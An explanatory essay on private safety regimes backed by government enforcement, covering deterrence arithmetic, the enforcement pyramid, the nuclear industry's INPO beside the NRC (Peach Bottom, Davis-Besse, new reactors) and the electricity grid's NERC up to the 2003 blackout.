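# Private safety regimes that rely on government enforcement as a backstop

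## What a government backstop is and how it changes a firm's choices

Companies in many industries write some of their own safety rules, pay for the inspections and punish members that fall short. Such a system is called a private regime, whether the industry itself or a private body runs it. American stockbrokers, chemical makers and nuclear plant operators have all worked under one, and the companies that train the most capable AI models now write safety rules of their own. Private regimes often have a government backstop, which is a public authority's power to compel or punish a firm when the private measures fail. How far a regime can rely on the backstop depends on whether the authority would act and whether the firms think it would.

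Suppose some restaurants in a seaside town form an association, write a hygiene code and hire an inspector. A restaurant that fails the inspection loses the association's window sticker. This is a private sanction, a penalty that the private regime imposes itself. If the owner keeps serving bad oysters, the association reports the restaurant to the county health department. The report is a referral, and the department's power to close the kitchen is the backstop. A restaurant that never joined the association is a free rider, because it gets customers from the town's reputation for clean food without helping to pay for the inspector.

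Private regimes are persistently vulnerable to free riding. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, traces this weakness to reputation. Outsiders can seldom tell a careful firm from a careless one, so one firm's accident hurts them all. After thousands died at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. Every firm also benefits from the industry's good reputation, whether or not it contributed to it. A private body has few ways to make firms contribute. It cannot force them to join, and a member can resign rather than accept punishment. Antitrust law, which forbids firms to combine against competition, also stops members from boycotting a rival and makes heavy fines legally risky.

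Joining does not solve the problem either. The dirtiest firms gain the most from a badge of good conduct, so they have the strongest reason to sign up (economists call this adverse selection). Once a firm has the badge, it has less reason to spend money on deserving it.

### Five forms of backstop

The loosest form of backstop is the threat of future regulation. No authority has power over the conduct yet, but firms behave well because a scandal might lead the legislature to act. American chemical makers started their safety programme, Responsible Care, partly for this reason. But a new law would apply to the whole industry, not only to the firm that provoked it. Suppose fifty firms would each lose $100 million under the law, and one firm's cheating raises the chance of the law by two percentage points. The cheating creates an expected loss of $100 million for the industry, but the cheating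 firm bears only $2 million of it, so the firm will still cheat if doing so earns it $20 million.

A regulator with its own legal powers may instead work alongside the private body. INPO, the nuclear industry's own institute, inspects American nuclear plants, whose operators also hold licences from a federal regulator. Such a regulator can find a violation without the private body's help, so a firm gains less when its peers keep quiet about its violations.

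When a backstop works by referral, the government acts only after the private body hands over the case. A violation therefore leads to a government penalty only if the body's staff decide to report a company whose dues pay their salaries and an agency with its own priorities decides to take the case.

Delegated enforcement under agency review ties the private body and the government together more closely. A statute lets the private body discipline firms, and a public agency can review and change its decisions. Such a body is called a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An American example is FINRA, which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The private body's own sanctions carry legal force, and a firm can't escape them by resigning from the body and staying in business.

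Finally, deception law punishes a company for breaking its public promises. In the United States, it rests mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It can make a voluntary code enforceable without a safety statute, but only to the extent that a company promised to follow it. A company that made few or vague promises has little to fear, and the law doesn't cover a free rider that made none.

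### A deterrence condition

A rough formula shows how private and public sanctions bear on a single firm. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drawing on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, used the basic version: non-compliance costs a firm the probability of detection multiplied by the cost if detected. With a private body in front and a public authority behind it, a calculating firm complies if

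G < p × [S + h × a × F/(1+r)^T]

Here G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that the private body detects it, and S is the private sanction. The chance that the body refers the case to the state is h, the chance that the state acts on the referral is a, and F is the public penalty. T is the delay in years before the public penalty arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the firm marks down future costs.

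Suppose cheating is worth $20 million to a firm. The private body detects it half the time (p = 0.5), imposes no sanction of its own (S = 0) and refers 40% of what it finds. The state acts on half of those referrals and imposes a $100 million penalty without delay. The expected cost of cheating is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million, so cheating is profitable even though the penalty is five times the gain.

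If the state acts on every referral (a = 1), the expected cost doubles to $20 million, which equals the gain and leaves the firm indifferent. If the penalty takes five years to arrive, at a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost drops to about $12.4 million and cheating is profitable again. To make up for the delay, the private body would need its own sanction of a little over $15 million.

The chance of detection, p, multiplies everything else, and private bodies can plausibly raise it. Braithwaite compared inspections of American securities dealers and found that the dealers' own association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while the SEC inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association in 1969. More inspections don't necessarily mean more detection, though, because a friendly inspector may visit often and find little.

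In the formula, tightening a standard raises the cost of complying, and therefore G, but leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The firms that comply do better, but more firms decide to risk the penalty. Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed that beyond some point, a stricter standard therefore makes overall performance worse.

### What the formula leaves out

Some firms cannot pay the full penalty. If the company in the example has only $60 million in assets, a $100 million penalty costs it only $60 million. With a = 1 and no delay, the expected cost of cheating is then $12 million instead of the $20 million the formula gave. The shortfall is far larger for a catastrophe that does billions of dollars of damage, and raising the fine does not reduce it. The authority has to act before the accident, by inspecting the plant or stopping its operation.

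A credible F also often makes members willing to accept S, but the formula treats the two penalties as independent. As Lenox points out, punishment in a voluntary programme works only on firms that agree to take it, and a caught member's decision depends on what it would face outside the programme. Suppose the private body refers every member that refuses to pay a fine to the state, which acts at once on half of those cases. Refusing costs an average of 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million, so the member would rather pay any private fine below that. If the fine is $45 million and the chance of detection is 50%, cheating has an expected cost of $22.5 million against a gain of $20 million, so the firm complies and the state may never have to open a case. Without the backstop, the body could charge no more than membership is worth to the firm, and antitrust law may not let it charge even that.

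Firms also comply for reasons that have little to do with calculation. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's years of interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anybody, he saw profit-making nursing homes agree to expensive changes. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Others cared only about money, and many people's motives changed from day to day. The fieldwork shows that these motives exist but, as Ayres and Braithwaite concede, not how common each one is.

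### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite concluded from this mixture that calculating firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator who mostly punishes will insult well-meaning firms, which respond by learning to fight the rules. They recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz had carried over from game theory into regulation. The regulator cooperates first, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it when it complies again. This depends on repeated dealings, because a firm that will meet the regulator only once and cares only about money will exploit the initial cooperation.

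To punish in proportion, the regulator needs sanctions of increasing severity. The book draws them as a pyramid because most regulatory activity should happen at the bottom. In its main example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves up to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and, at the top, its permanent loss.

The middle rungs matter because how likely the state is to impose a penalty (a) depends on the penalty's size (F), though the deterrence condition treats the two as independent. If an agency's only effective power is a drastic one, such as taking a television station off the air, firms know the agency won't use it over an ordinary offence. A larger penalty can therefore deter less. With the same p and h as before, a $1 billion penalty that the state would impose in one case out of a hundred gives an expected cost of $2 million,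 while the $100 million penalty that it imposes half the time gives $10 million.

The pyramid also deals with delay. A firm that expects to negotiate in the end has good reason to hold out, because doing so postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making delay expensive by increasing penalties and inspections for as long as the firm resists.

They set a second pyramid beside the first, aimed at a whole industry. Its base is self-regulation. If that fails, the state moves up to "enforced self-regulation", then to direct command with discretionary punishment, and finally to command with automatic punishment. If the government's threat to escalate is credible, the trade association has a reason to discipline the industry's free riders, because they could bring tighter rules on every firm. This is their answer to the fifty-firm problem. The threat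 still falls on the industry as a whole, but the association, which has the industry's $100 million at stake rather than one firm's $2 million, passes it on to the firm responsible.

Ayres and Braithwaite point to research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies that identified a group of "benign big guns". These agencies could take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but they hardly ever used such powers or even prosecuted. That fits the theory, but it would also fit a group of agencies too close to their industries to act, and the data could not be used to measure how well any of the agencies achieved its goals. They present the pattern as a basis for speculation, which seems right.

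### Firms that write rules the state can enforce

Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, the second step of the industry-wide pyramid, in 1982. The state compels each company to write safety rules fitted to its own operations. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and outside groups may comment. The company's internal compliance group then enforces the rules, while government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the company's own approved rules is an offence under public law.

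The case for having firms police themselves under a government backstop is that insiders can detect more than government inspectors can. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. At another company, a quality manager slipped under-strength samples into the production run to catch laboratory staff who were approving results without proper checks. A government inspector had no legal power to do this. Braithwaite concluded that companies are more capable of regulating themselves, but not that they are more willing, so the scheme relies on government enforcement to motivate them.

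In a looser arrangement, which Ayres and Braithwaite call coregulation, an industry body writes one code for all its members under some government oversight. Most private regimes that rely on a public backstop are closer to this than to the version in which each firm writes its own rules, but the objections to that version apply to coregulation too. Approving thousands of sets of rules takes staff, although in American coal mining about 90% of dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the companies filled in. A compliance group can be too lenient with its employer. Most seriously, a company that writes its own rules can write them to evade the spirit of the law, and its lawyers will spend more hours on the wording than any official does. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no satisfactory answer to this, but reply that firms also evade complicated government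 rules, that simple rules make convictions easier, and that only experience can settle which is worse. An agency can at least keep a strict default rule to impose on any firm whose own proposal falls short.

### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Ayres and Braithwaite ask how a state can get good private rules by threatening something harsher. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett ask how little firms can do and still avert the same threat. They study pollution, but the reasoning applies to any costly safeguard.

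The model is a game in three stages. First, the firms choose an amount of voluntary pollution control, V, which may be zero. Consumers then see V and decide whether to organise. If they do, each pays a share f of the fixed cost of getting informed and coordinated, plus an amount m for lobbying. The firms lobby on the other side, and the contest produces a legal requirement, M, on top of V. Finally, the firms produce and compete, and their costs rise with the total, V + M. Everyone looks ahead, so the firms choose V knowing how consumers will respond.

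Writing U for the value that a consumer places on a given level of control, consumers stay at home when, in simplified form,

U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f

This is why the private rule is weaker than the law consumers could have won. Seeking a law costs them m + f, so firms only have to offer enough that the remaining gain from a law wouldn't cover that cost. If a law would be worth $100 to each household and winning it would cost each household $30, a voluntary measure worth a little over $70 is enough. (In the full model, the $100 also changes, because voluntary control raises the total level of control that seeking a law would produce.) In the model, lobbying already yields weaker controls than the social optimum, and Maxwell and colleagues find that self-regulation may end up even further from it.

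Firms can forestall regulation only when the cost to consumers of organising is moderate. When the cost is very high, consumers pose no threat and the firms do nothing. When it is low, the firms would need so much voluntary control to keep consumers from organising that they may prefer to fight. Forestalling works over a wider range of costs if the firms can coordinate, so the paper favours antitrust rules that let an industry agree on voluntary controls.

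The paper's evidence comes from American data on seventeen toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, and the statistical method allowed for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation affects what firms do, but membership measures that threat only indirectly. Federal law began to require public disclosure of releases in 1987. The paper treats disclosure as increasing the threat of regulation, but embarrassment could have had a similar effect on releases.

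Weaker rules need not leave the public worse off. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, both consumers and firms come out ahead once the resources saved by not lobbying are counted. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) explains to a general audience that if the industry does too little, activists can use the resources they saved to press for a law later. Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (2010) finds that the effect on welfare depends on the policy instruments available to the regulator.

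Maxwell and colleagues also assume that the voluntary control a firm adopts in the first stage of the game is binding, as it is when a firm builds cleaner equipment into its plant or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. Much depends on this assumption, because many safety codes are easier to undo. If a firm can drop its code once the legislature has moved on, consumers have given up the law in exchange for a promise that doesn't bind the firm, and they must organise again to restore the threat of legislation.

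## Nuclear power: inspection by peers beside a federal regulator

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and still fund it. INPO inspects the safety of every nuclear power plant in the country. The law doesn't require utilities to belong, but all of them do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the same plants, sends its own inspectors and can order a plant to close.

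### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control panel did not show the operators clearly what was happening, and they cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, about 144,000 people left the area, but very little radioactivity escaped. Health studies over two decades found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. The accident did more harm to the industry than to public health. In one survey, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, and the NRC stopped granting operating licences until the following year, even to utilities that had nothing to do with the accident.

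Walker and Wellock report that similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Officials told Rees (1994), for *Hostages of Each Other*, that each utility at that time was an "island unto itself". A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to strict government ones. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. This account comes from *Lessons Learned*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

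The Price-Anderson Act also gave the utilities a financial reason to inspect one another. It limits what a plant's owner can owe after an accident and makes all reactor owners share the cost of a large one. Sharing the cost doesn't make a careless utility more careful, since the others pay most of the bill. Devanney, who writes an opinion blog on nuclear power, argues that the utilities realised only after Three Mile Island that they were in effect each other's insurers, and that they founded INPO in response. The damage to the industry's reputation would explain INPO's founding just as well.

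### How INPO inspects a plant

An INPO inspection team has about twenty members. A third are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for up to two years. The rest come from other plants for a single inspection, never from the utility under review. INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years, and there were 66 sites in 2010.

An inspection takes five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The inspectors first study data that the plant has sent. On site they watch the operators handle simulated emergencies and, if the timing allows, a real start-up or shutdown. They also examine maintenance, engineering and how the plant deals with its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim at ticking boxes. The plant must answer the report with a list of planned actions. INPO watches weak plants more closely and arranges help from other utilities.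 It posts findings that would be useful elsewhere on a private website for its members, with the plant's name removed; no such system existed before Three Mile Island.

INPO needs skilled people for this work, and it pays them what the industry would, which government agencies often can't do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Each utility contributed to the budget according to the number of reactors it owned.

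INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes, and the NRC relies directly on that accreditation. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Scott Morris, a former NRC official who is now a consultant, says the agency delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO, "so to speak". He is right to qualify the claim, because the NRC tightened its own requirements for training, testing and licensing operators after Three Mile Island, and a utility that satisfies INPO still answers to the agency.

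### Ratings, peer pressure and insurance

INPO grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. When the oil spill commission studied INPO, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

The public doesn't see the grades. Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that earned a 1. One former head of a utility's nuclear operations compared a 1 to winning an Academy Award. Some good grades become public because companies have a reason to advertise them, which they don't have for a 4. Holtec International's *Palisades’ Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the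 Plant’s Restart* (2026), which introduced the new nuclear chief of a Michigan plant, mentioned that his former plant had achieved an "INPO 1 rating".

A bad grade also costs money. Utilities insure their nuclear plants, and their losses when a plant stops running, through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own together. NEIL's staff may read the grades at INPO's office, though they can't take copies away, and NEIL charges well-rated sites lower premiums. It also requires policyholders to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had left by 2010, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

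A utility can't easily escape INPO's judgement by resigning, because NEIL has made resignation expensive. INPO can therefore impose a substantial private sanction (S in the deterrence condition) without the NRC's help. Still, a company that prefers not to change can tolerate a higher premium, and in the 1980s one company resisted INPO for years.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO didn't publish its reports on the plant, but parts of them reached newspapers and a newsletter, *The Nuclear Monitor*. TMI-Alert, a local advocacy group critical of the company, collected those parts in a chronology.

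In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant and described the problems as longstanding. A year later it listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, J. Lee Everett, in January 1986. He called standards at the plant unacceptably low and said he feared that its careless handling of radioactive material might spread contamination beyond the site. He added that nothing would improve until Everett personally told his organisation that it had to change.

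The NRC's view of the plant was less consistent. One of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the agency charged no violation. In June 1986, the NRC described the operators in a report as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. That month, it also fined the company $200,000 over mistakes with the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. In July, it told a congressional committee that Peach Bottom was one of the ten most hazardous plants in the country, apparently because the company was preoccupied with building another plant.

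On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on shift, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. *Lessons Learned* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, while TMI-Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* attributes it to misconduct by the operators and the company. INPO had issued its first warning 27 months before the order.

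The shutdown alone didn't change the company's management. In September, INPO put the plant in its lowest category. Its inspectors returned in October and found more than 6,000 open maintenance requests. Of 23 technical drawings they checked in one control room, 22 were out of date. The company drew up a reorganisation plan, which the NRC declined to review because it didn't address weaknesses in top management. In January 1988, Pate attacked the revised plan, saying that most of the managers who had failed for years were still in the key positions. An industry panel convened by INPO also condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant. The company's president resigned on 3 February, and Everett retired in April.

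INPO saw the decline early and identified its cause, but it had no legal power to close the plant, and the company could disregard its findings for more than two years. The NRC had that power but was slow to use it. After the NRC closed the plant, the company lost money every month and couldn't reopen without the agency's approval, so it could no longer ignore INPO. The industry's criticism then helped the NRC. When a federal official calls for a chief executive's removal, the company can reply that he doesn't understand the business, but it could hardly say that about a panel of its peers.

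The NRC's fine mattered much less than the closure. In August 1988, the agency proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. By then, the company estimated that the shutdown had cost it more than $90 million. Ayres and Braithwaite warn about regulators whose only effective sanction is too drastic to use, and their warning partly applies here. The NRC had fined the company repeatedly in the years before 1987, with little effect, and closing the plant was a far more severe step.

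Rees, whose book draws on well over one hundred interviews, presents INPO as a powerful force for change and calls the system "communitarian regulation", meaning that members of an industry hold one another to shared standards. At Peach Bottom, disapproval from the rest of the industry forced the executives out, but only after the NRC had closed their plant. According to the oil spill commission, people in the industry understood from then on that INPO had "a great deal of clout". An executive who later received a bad grade had a recent example of where ignoring it could lead, so INPO may have needed the NRC's help less often.

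### How much credit INPO deserves

American plants improved greatly in INPO's first thirty years. They ran more efficiently and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. The commission attributes these gains "in part" to INPO. According to Camacho, a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where the aim was safety rather than efficiency.

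It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also changed its rules in those years. After Three Mile Island, it demanded better operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and opened an office to study reports of malfunctions. It also worked with industry groups to promote simulators, so even a single improvement may have several causes. The utilities had a commercial motive too. Jeff Place, an executive vice president of INPO, puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, which a company would want to avoid even if no one graded its plants.

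Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. Fewer emergency shutdowns usually mean fewer equipment failures and operator errors, but a plant can run without interruption because its managers are putting off an inspection.

The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island does not show that the system has made severe accidents as rare as the public would want. Roughly 100 reactors running for 45 years make about 4,500 reactor-years. If the true rate were one severe accident in 3,000 reactor-years, or one every 30 years across the fleet, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be more than 20%.

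Peach Bottom is better evidence of INPO's contribution than the fleet averages are, because INPO diagnosed the problem before the NRC acted. But it is one case, and INPO's other successes and failures are mostly confidential.

### Secrecy, deference and Davis-Besse

Confidentiality is the oldest complaint against INPO. People who live near a plant can't learn its grade, though the insurer can. In September 1988, with Peach Bottom still closed, the governor of Pennsylvania ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files on the plant, after asking the company for information for months. The company appealed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog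 group Project on Government Oversight, concluded that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to regulate it.

These critics' best example was the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers found a football-sized hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten away the structural steel. An NRC inspection team found that only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressurised coolant. The vessel's designers had never counted on the lining to do this.

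David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that boric acid crystals had covered the vessel so thickly in 1998 that people at the plant couldn't see the metal. He said the owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to report earlier signs of corrosion to the NRC. The working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the agency's staff also knew about acid on the lid but didn't inspect it, knew about leaks but didn't pursue them, and believed that dry boric acid was not corrosive. The notes also cite letters from 1993 and 1995 in which the industry argued that an existing programme would let plants find leaks before they became a real problem.

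In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough to draft an emergency order that would have shut the plant for an inspection. Senior officials held the order back, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later criticised the NRC because problems in its programmes that had contributed to the incident persisted, even though both agencies had already identified them. The failure was in a, the chance that the state acts, because the NRC hesitated despite having inspectors on site and the legal power to close the plant.

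INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't readily tell whether its inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse or gave the plant a low grade and were ignored. Either way, they didn't get it repaired. After the discovery, INPO sent utilities a confidential report, which somebody leaked to the *New York Times*. In it, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media.

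*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary of the task force's findings, concludes that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from other plants, and that the discovery surprised both the NRC and the industry. These shared failures weaken the case for having two inspectors. Two bodies that each catch half of all serious problems will together catch three quarters if their mistakes are unrelated. But if both believe that a deposit is harmless, the second inspection adds nothing. Many INPO inspectors come from other plants, so they notice bad practice quickly but are also likely to share any mistaken beliefs held across the industry.

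INPO's defenders have reasonable replies to some of these complaints. Plant staff may speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and chief executives may accept blunt criticism more readily in private. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at specific plants, so the government learns of its most important findings. Although utilities fund INPO through dues, they can't easily switch to a more lenient inspector, because NEIL insists on INPO or an equivalent. The NRC's worst mistake at Davis-Besse was to ignore its own inspectors, and it could have made that mistake even if INPO had never existed.

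None of this fully answers the objection to secrecy. If INPO decides that a problem isn't serious enough to report, the NRC may never hear of it, and the public can't check whether that judgment is right. The NRC did punish FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse. NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* puts the fine at more than $5 million, and the plant stayed closed until the company had replaced the lid and changed how it managed safety. But the NRC imposed the fine only after the lining had prevented the accident that the fine was meant to deter.

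### New reactors and fewer inspections

INPO developed among large utilities that ran similar plants, shared an insurer and remembered Three Mile Island. Many of the companies now designing reactors are start-ups, and most have never built one. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment, and the other four either didn't reply or didn't say whether they would join.

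Suppliers in INPO's programme have looser ties to it than member utilities do, and INPO was recruiting more successfully outside the pilot. Eleven suppliers had joined, including Westinghouse and GE Vernova Hitachi, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven. Many of the start-ups were years from selling electricity, so INPO had little to inspect yet. They also had reason to wait because INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants. Morris observed that newcomers who haven't seen INPO improve a plant's reliability tend to regard it as more red tape. But a start-up outside INPO is a potential free rider, and an accident at its reactor would hurt every utility that pays INPO's dues.

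Four of these companies soon had reactors that reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction: Antares Nuclear on 4 June, Valar Atomics on 18 June, Deployable Energy on 30 June and Aalo on 4 July, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). None of the four was on INPO's April list of suppliers. By early November, five new designs had reached criticality since June, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

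The risk from these machines is much smaller than from a commercial plant. The Department of Energy (2026) described the start-up of Aalo's reactor as a "zero-power" demonstration, and Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* notes that the programme's reactors are test prototypes rather than plants built for customers. The department, rather than the NRC, authorised them. Aalo will need the NRC's approval before it can sell power from its commercial design. At about the same time, insurers may push the start-ups towards INPO, because they consult its standards when deciding whom to cover.

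The NRC has been cutting back its oversight of existing plants at the direction of the White House. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". In May, the head of the industry's lobby group put the planned cut in routine inspections at 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). Nieh has also promised to run the agency on principles from an INPO guide, Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reported.

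The argument for fewer NRC inspections has some merit. If INPO's inspectors are more thorough, some of the NRC's visits may find nothing that INPO would have missed, and the agency keeps its power to close a plant. But the NRC has to know when to use that power, and with fewer inspections it depends more on what INPO decides to tell it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose INPO finds 60% of serious problems and reports half of those to the NRC, while the NRC's own inspectors independently find 40%. Between the two sources, the NRC learns of 58% of serious problems. If the NRC cuts its inspections by 40% and its inspectors find 40% fewer problems, they catch only 24%, and the share the NRC learns of drops to about 47%. To make up the difference, INPO would have to report three quarters of what it finds. Detection might fall by less if the NRC drops its least useful inspections first, but INPO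 would still have to report more of its own members' problems to keep the NRC as well informed.

The cuts could also affect whether the newcomers join. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, told Camacho that it was too early for the company to commit fully to INPO's framework, because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors.

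## Electricity: the same private rules before and after they became enforceable

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that American power stations and high-voltage lines follow to prevent large blackouts. The industry founded it in 1968, but federal law didn't require anyone to follow its rules until June 2007. Since then, a company that breaks one can face a fine of $1 million a day or more. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a federal agency, oversees NERC and can also impose fines itself. Much of what NERC's rules required stayed the same when they became enforceable, so comparing its record before and after 2007 can help show what difference enforcement made. It is hard to tell how INPO would have done without a government regulator, because the NRC has been there since INPO was founded.

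### Peer pressure among monopolies

The grid could store almost no electricity, so supply had to match demand at every moment. Utilities connected their networks to share spare capacity and use larger, cheaper power stations. But the connections let a failure on one company's lines spread to its neighbours. In November 1965, a failure in Ontario cut power to about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States.

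Two years later, a bill in Congress proposed a council to coordinate the utilities. The bill failed, but it encouraged the industry to set up its own council, NERC, according to NERC's *Milestones* timeline. NERC maintained guides to planning the grid, and later to running it, but couldn't penalise a utility that ignored them. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes compliance as relying entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. First and Faugust are lawyers at FERC, writing in a personal capacity.

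At first, peer pressure had a fair chance of working. About 200 utilities each held a monopoly in their own territory, where the state required them to serve every customer and checked the quality of the service. They dealt with the same neighbouring utilities year after year, and a utility that spent money on trimming trees or training operators didn't lose customers to a cheaper rival. Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005) judge in *Electric Utility Restructuring*, a report for Congress, that the voluntary system worked well in the last three decades of the twentieth century.

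That verdict is too favorable, because New York City lost power in 1977 and two large blackouts hit the western states in 1996. After the 1977 blackout, Congress allowed the federal government to propose voluntary reliability standards, but the government never did.

### Competition and the request for a law

Laws passed in 1978 and 1992 opened the wholesale electricity market to competition. Many power stations now belonged to companies with no duty to serve anyone, and traders entered and left the market irregularly. The gain from cheating (G in the deterrence condition) rose, because a company could keep the money it saved on reliability as profit or use it to lower prices. Peer pressure also has less effect on a trader that may leave the business next year. Trading also sent power along lines that utilities had designed for other purposes. An industry association reported that congestion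 on the transmission system more than tripled between August 1999 and August 2000.

NERC's board said in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. After the 1996 blackouts, some western utilities signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules, which gave the private regime its own sanction, but only against companies that had agreed to it. In 1997, a NERC-appointed panel and a Department of Energy task force both concluded that only a federal law could solve the problem. NERC's panel wanted the industry to keep writing the rules under government oversight. NERC's designers borrowed heavily from the bodies that police stockbrokers under the SEC.

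Maxwell and colleagues model an industry that adopts voluntary measures to avoid a law, but the electricity industry asked for one. Utilities, rural cooperatives, large industrial customers and the energy trader Enron all supported the same proposed text, which NERC's board approved on 1 February 1999. The difference probably arises because a careful utility can lose power when a careless neighbour violates the rules, so it gains directly from a law that binds the neighbour too.

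Even so, the text took six and a half years to become law. The drafters had argued over the powers of regional bodies and how to divide authority between the states and the federal government. Abel and colleagues report that opponents of a role for FERC said it had no experience with reliability and would have to depend on NERC for expertise. Supporters in Congress put the text into broader bills to restructure the industry. Such bills also raised other contested questions, such as whether federal officials could overrule a state on where to build a transmission line. The provision had wide support but may have had to wait for agreement on the rest.

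### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had let trees grow too close to its transmission lines. As a result, it lost three 345-kilovolt lines and a smaller one on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Its alarm system had also failed, so its operators received no new alarms after 2:14 p.m. and took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect a fault, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). The outages spread from Ohio to other states and Canada, cutting off power to about 50 million people and causing roughly $10 billion in economic losses.

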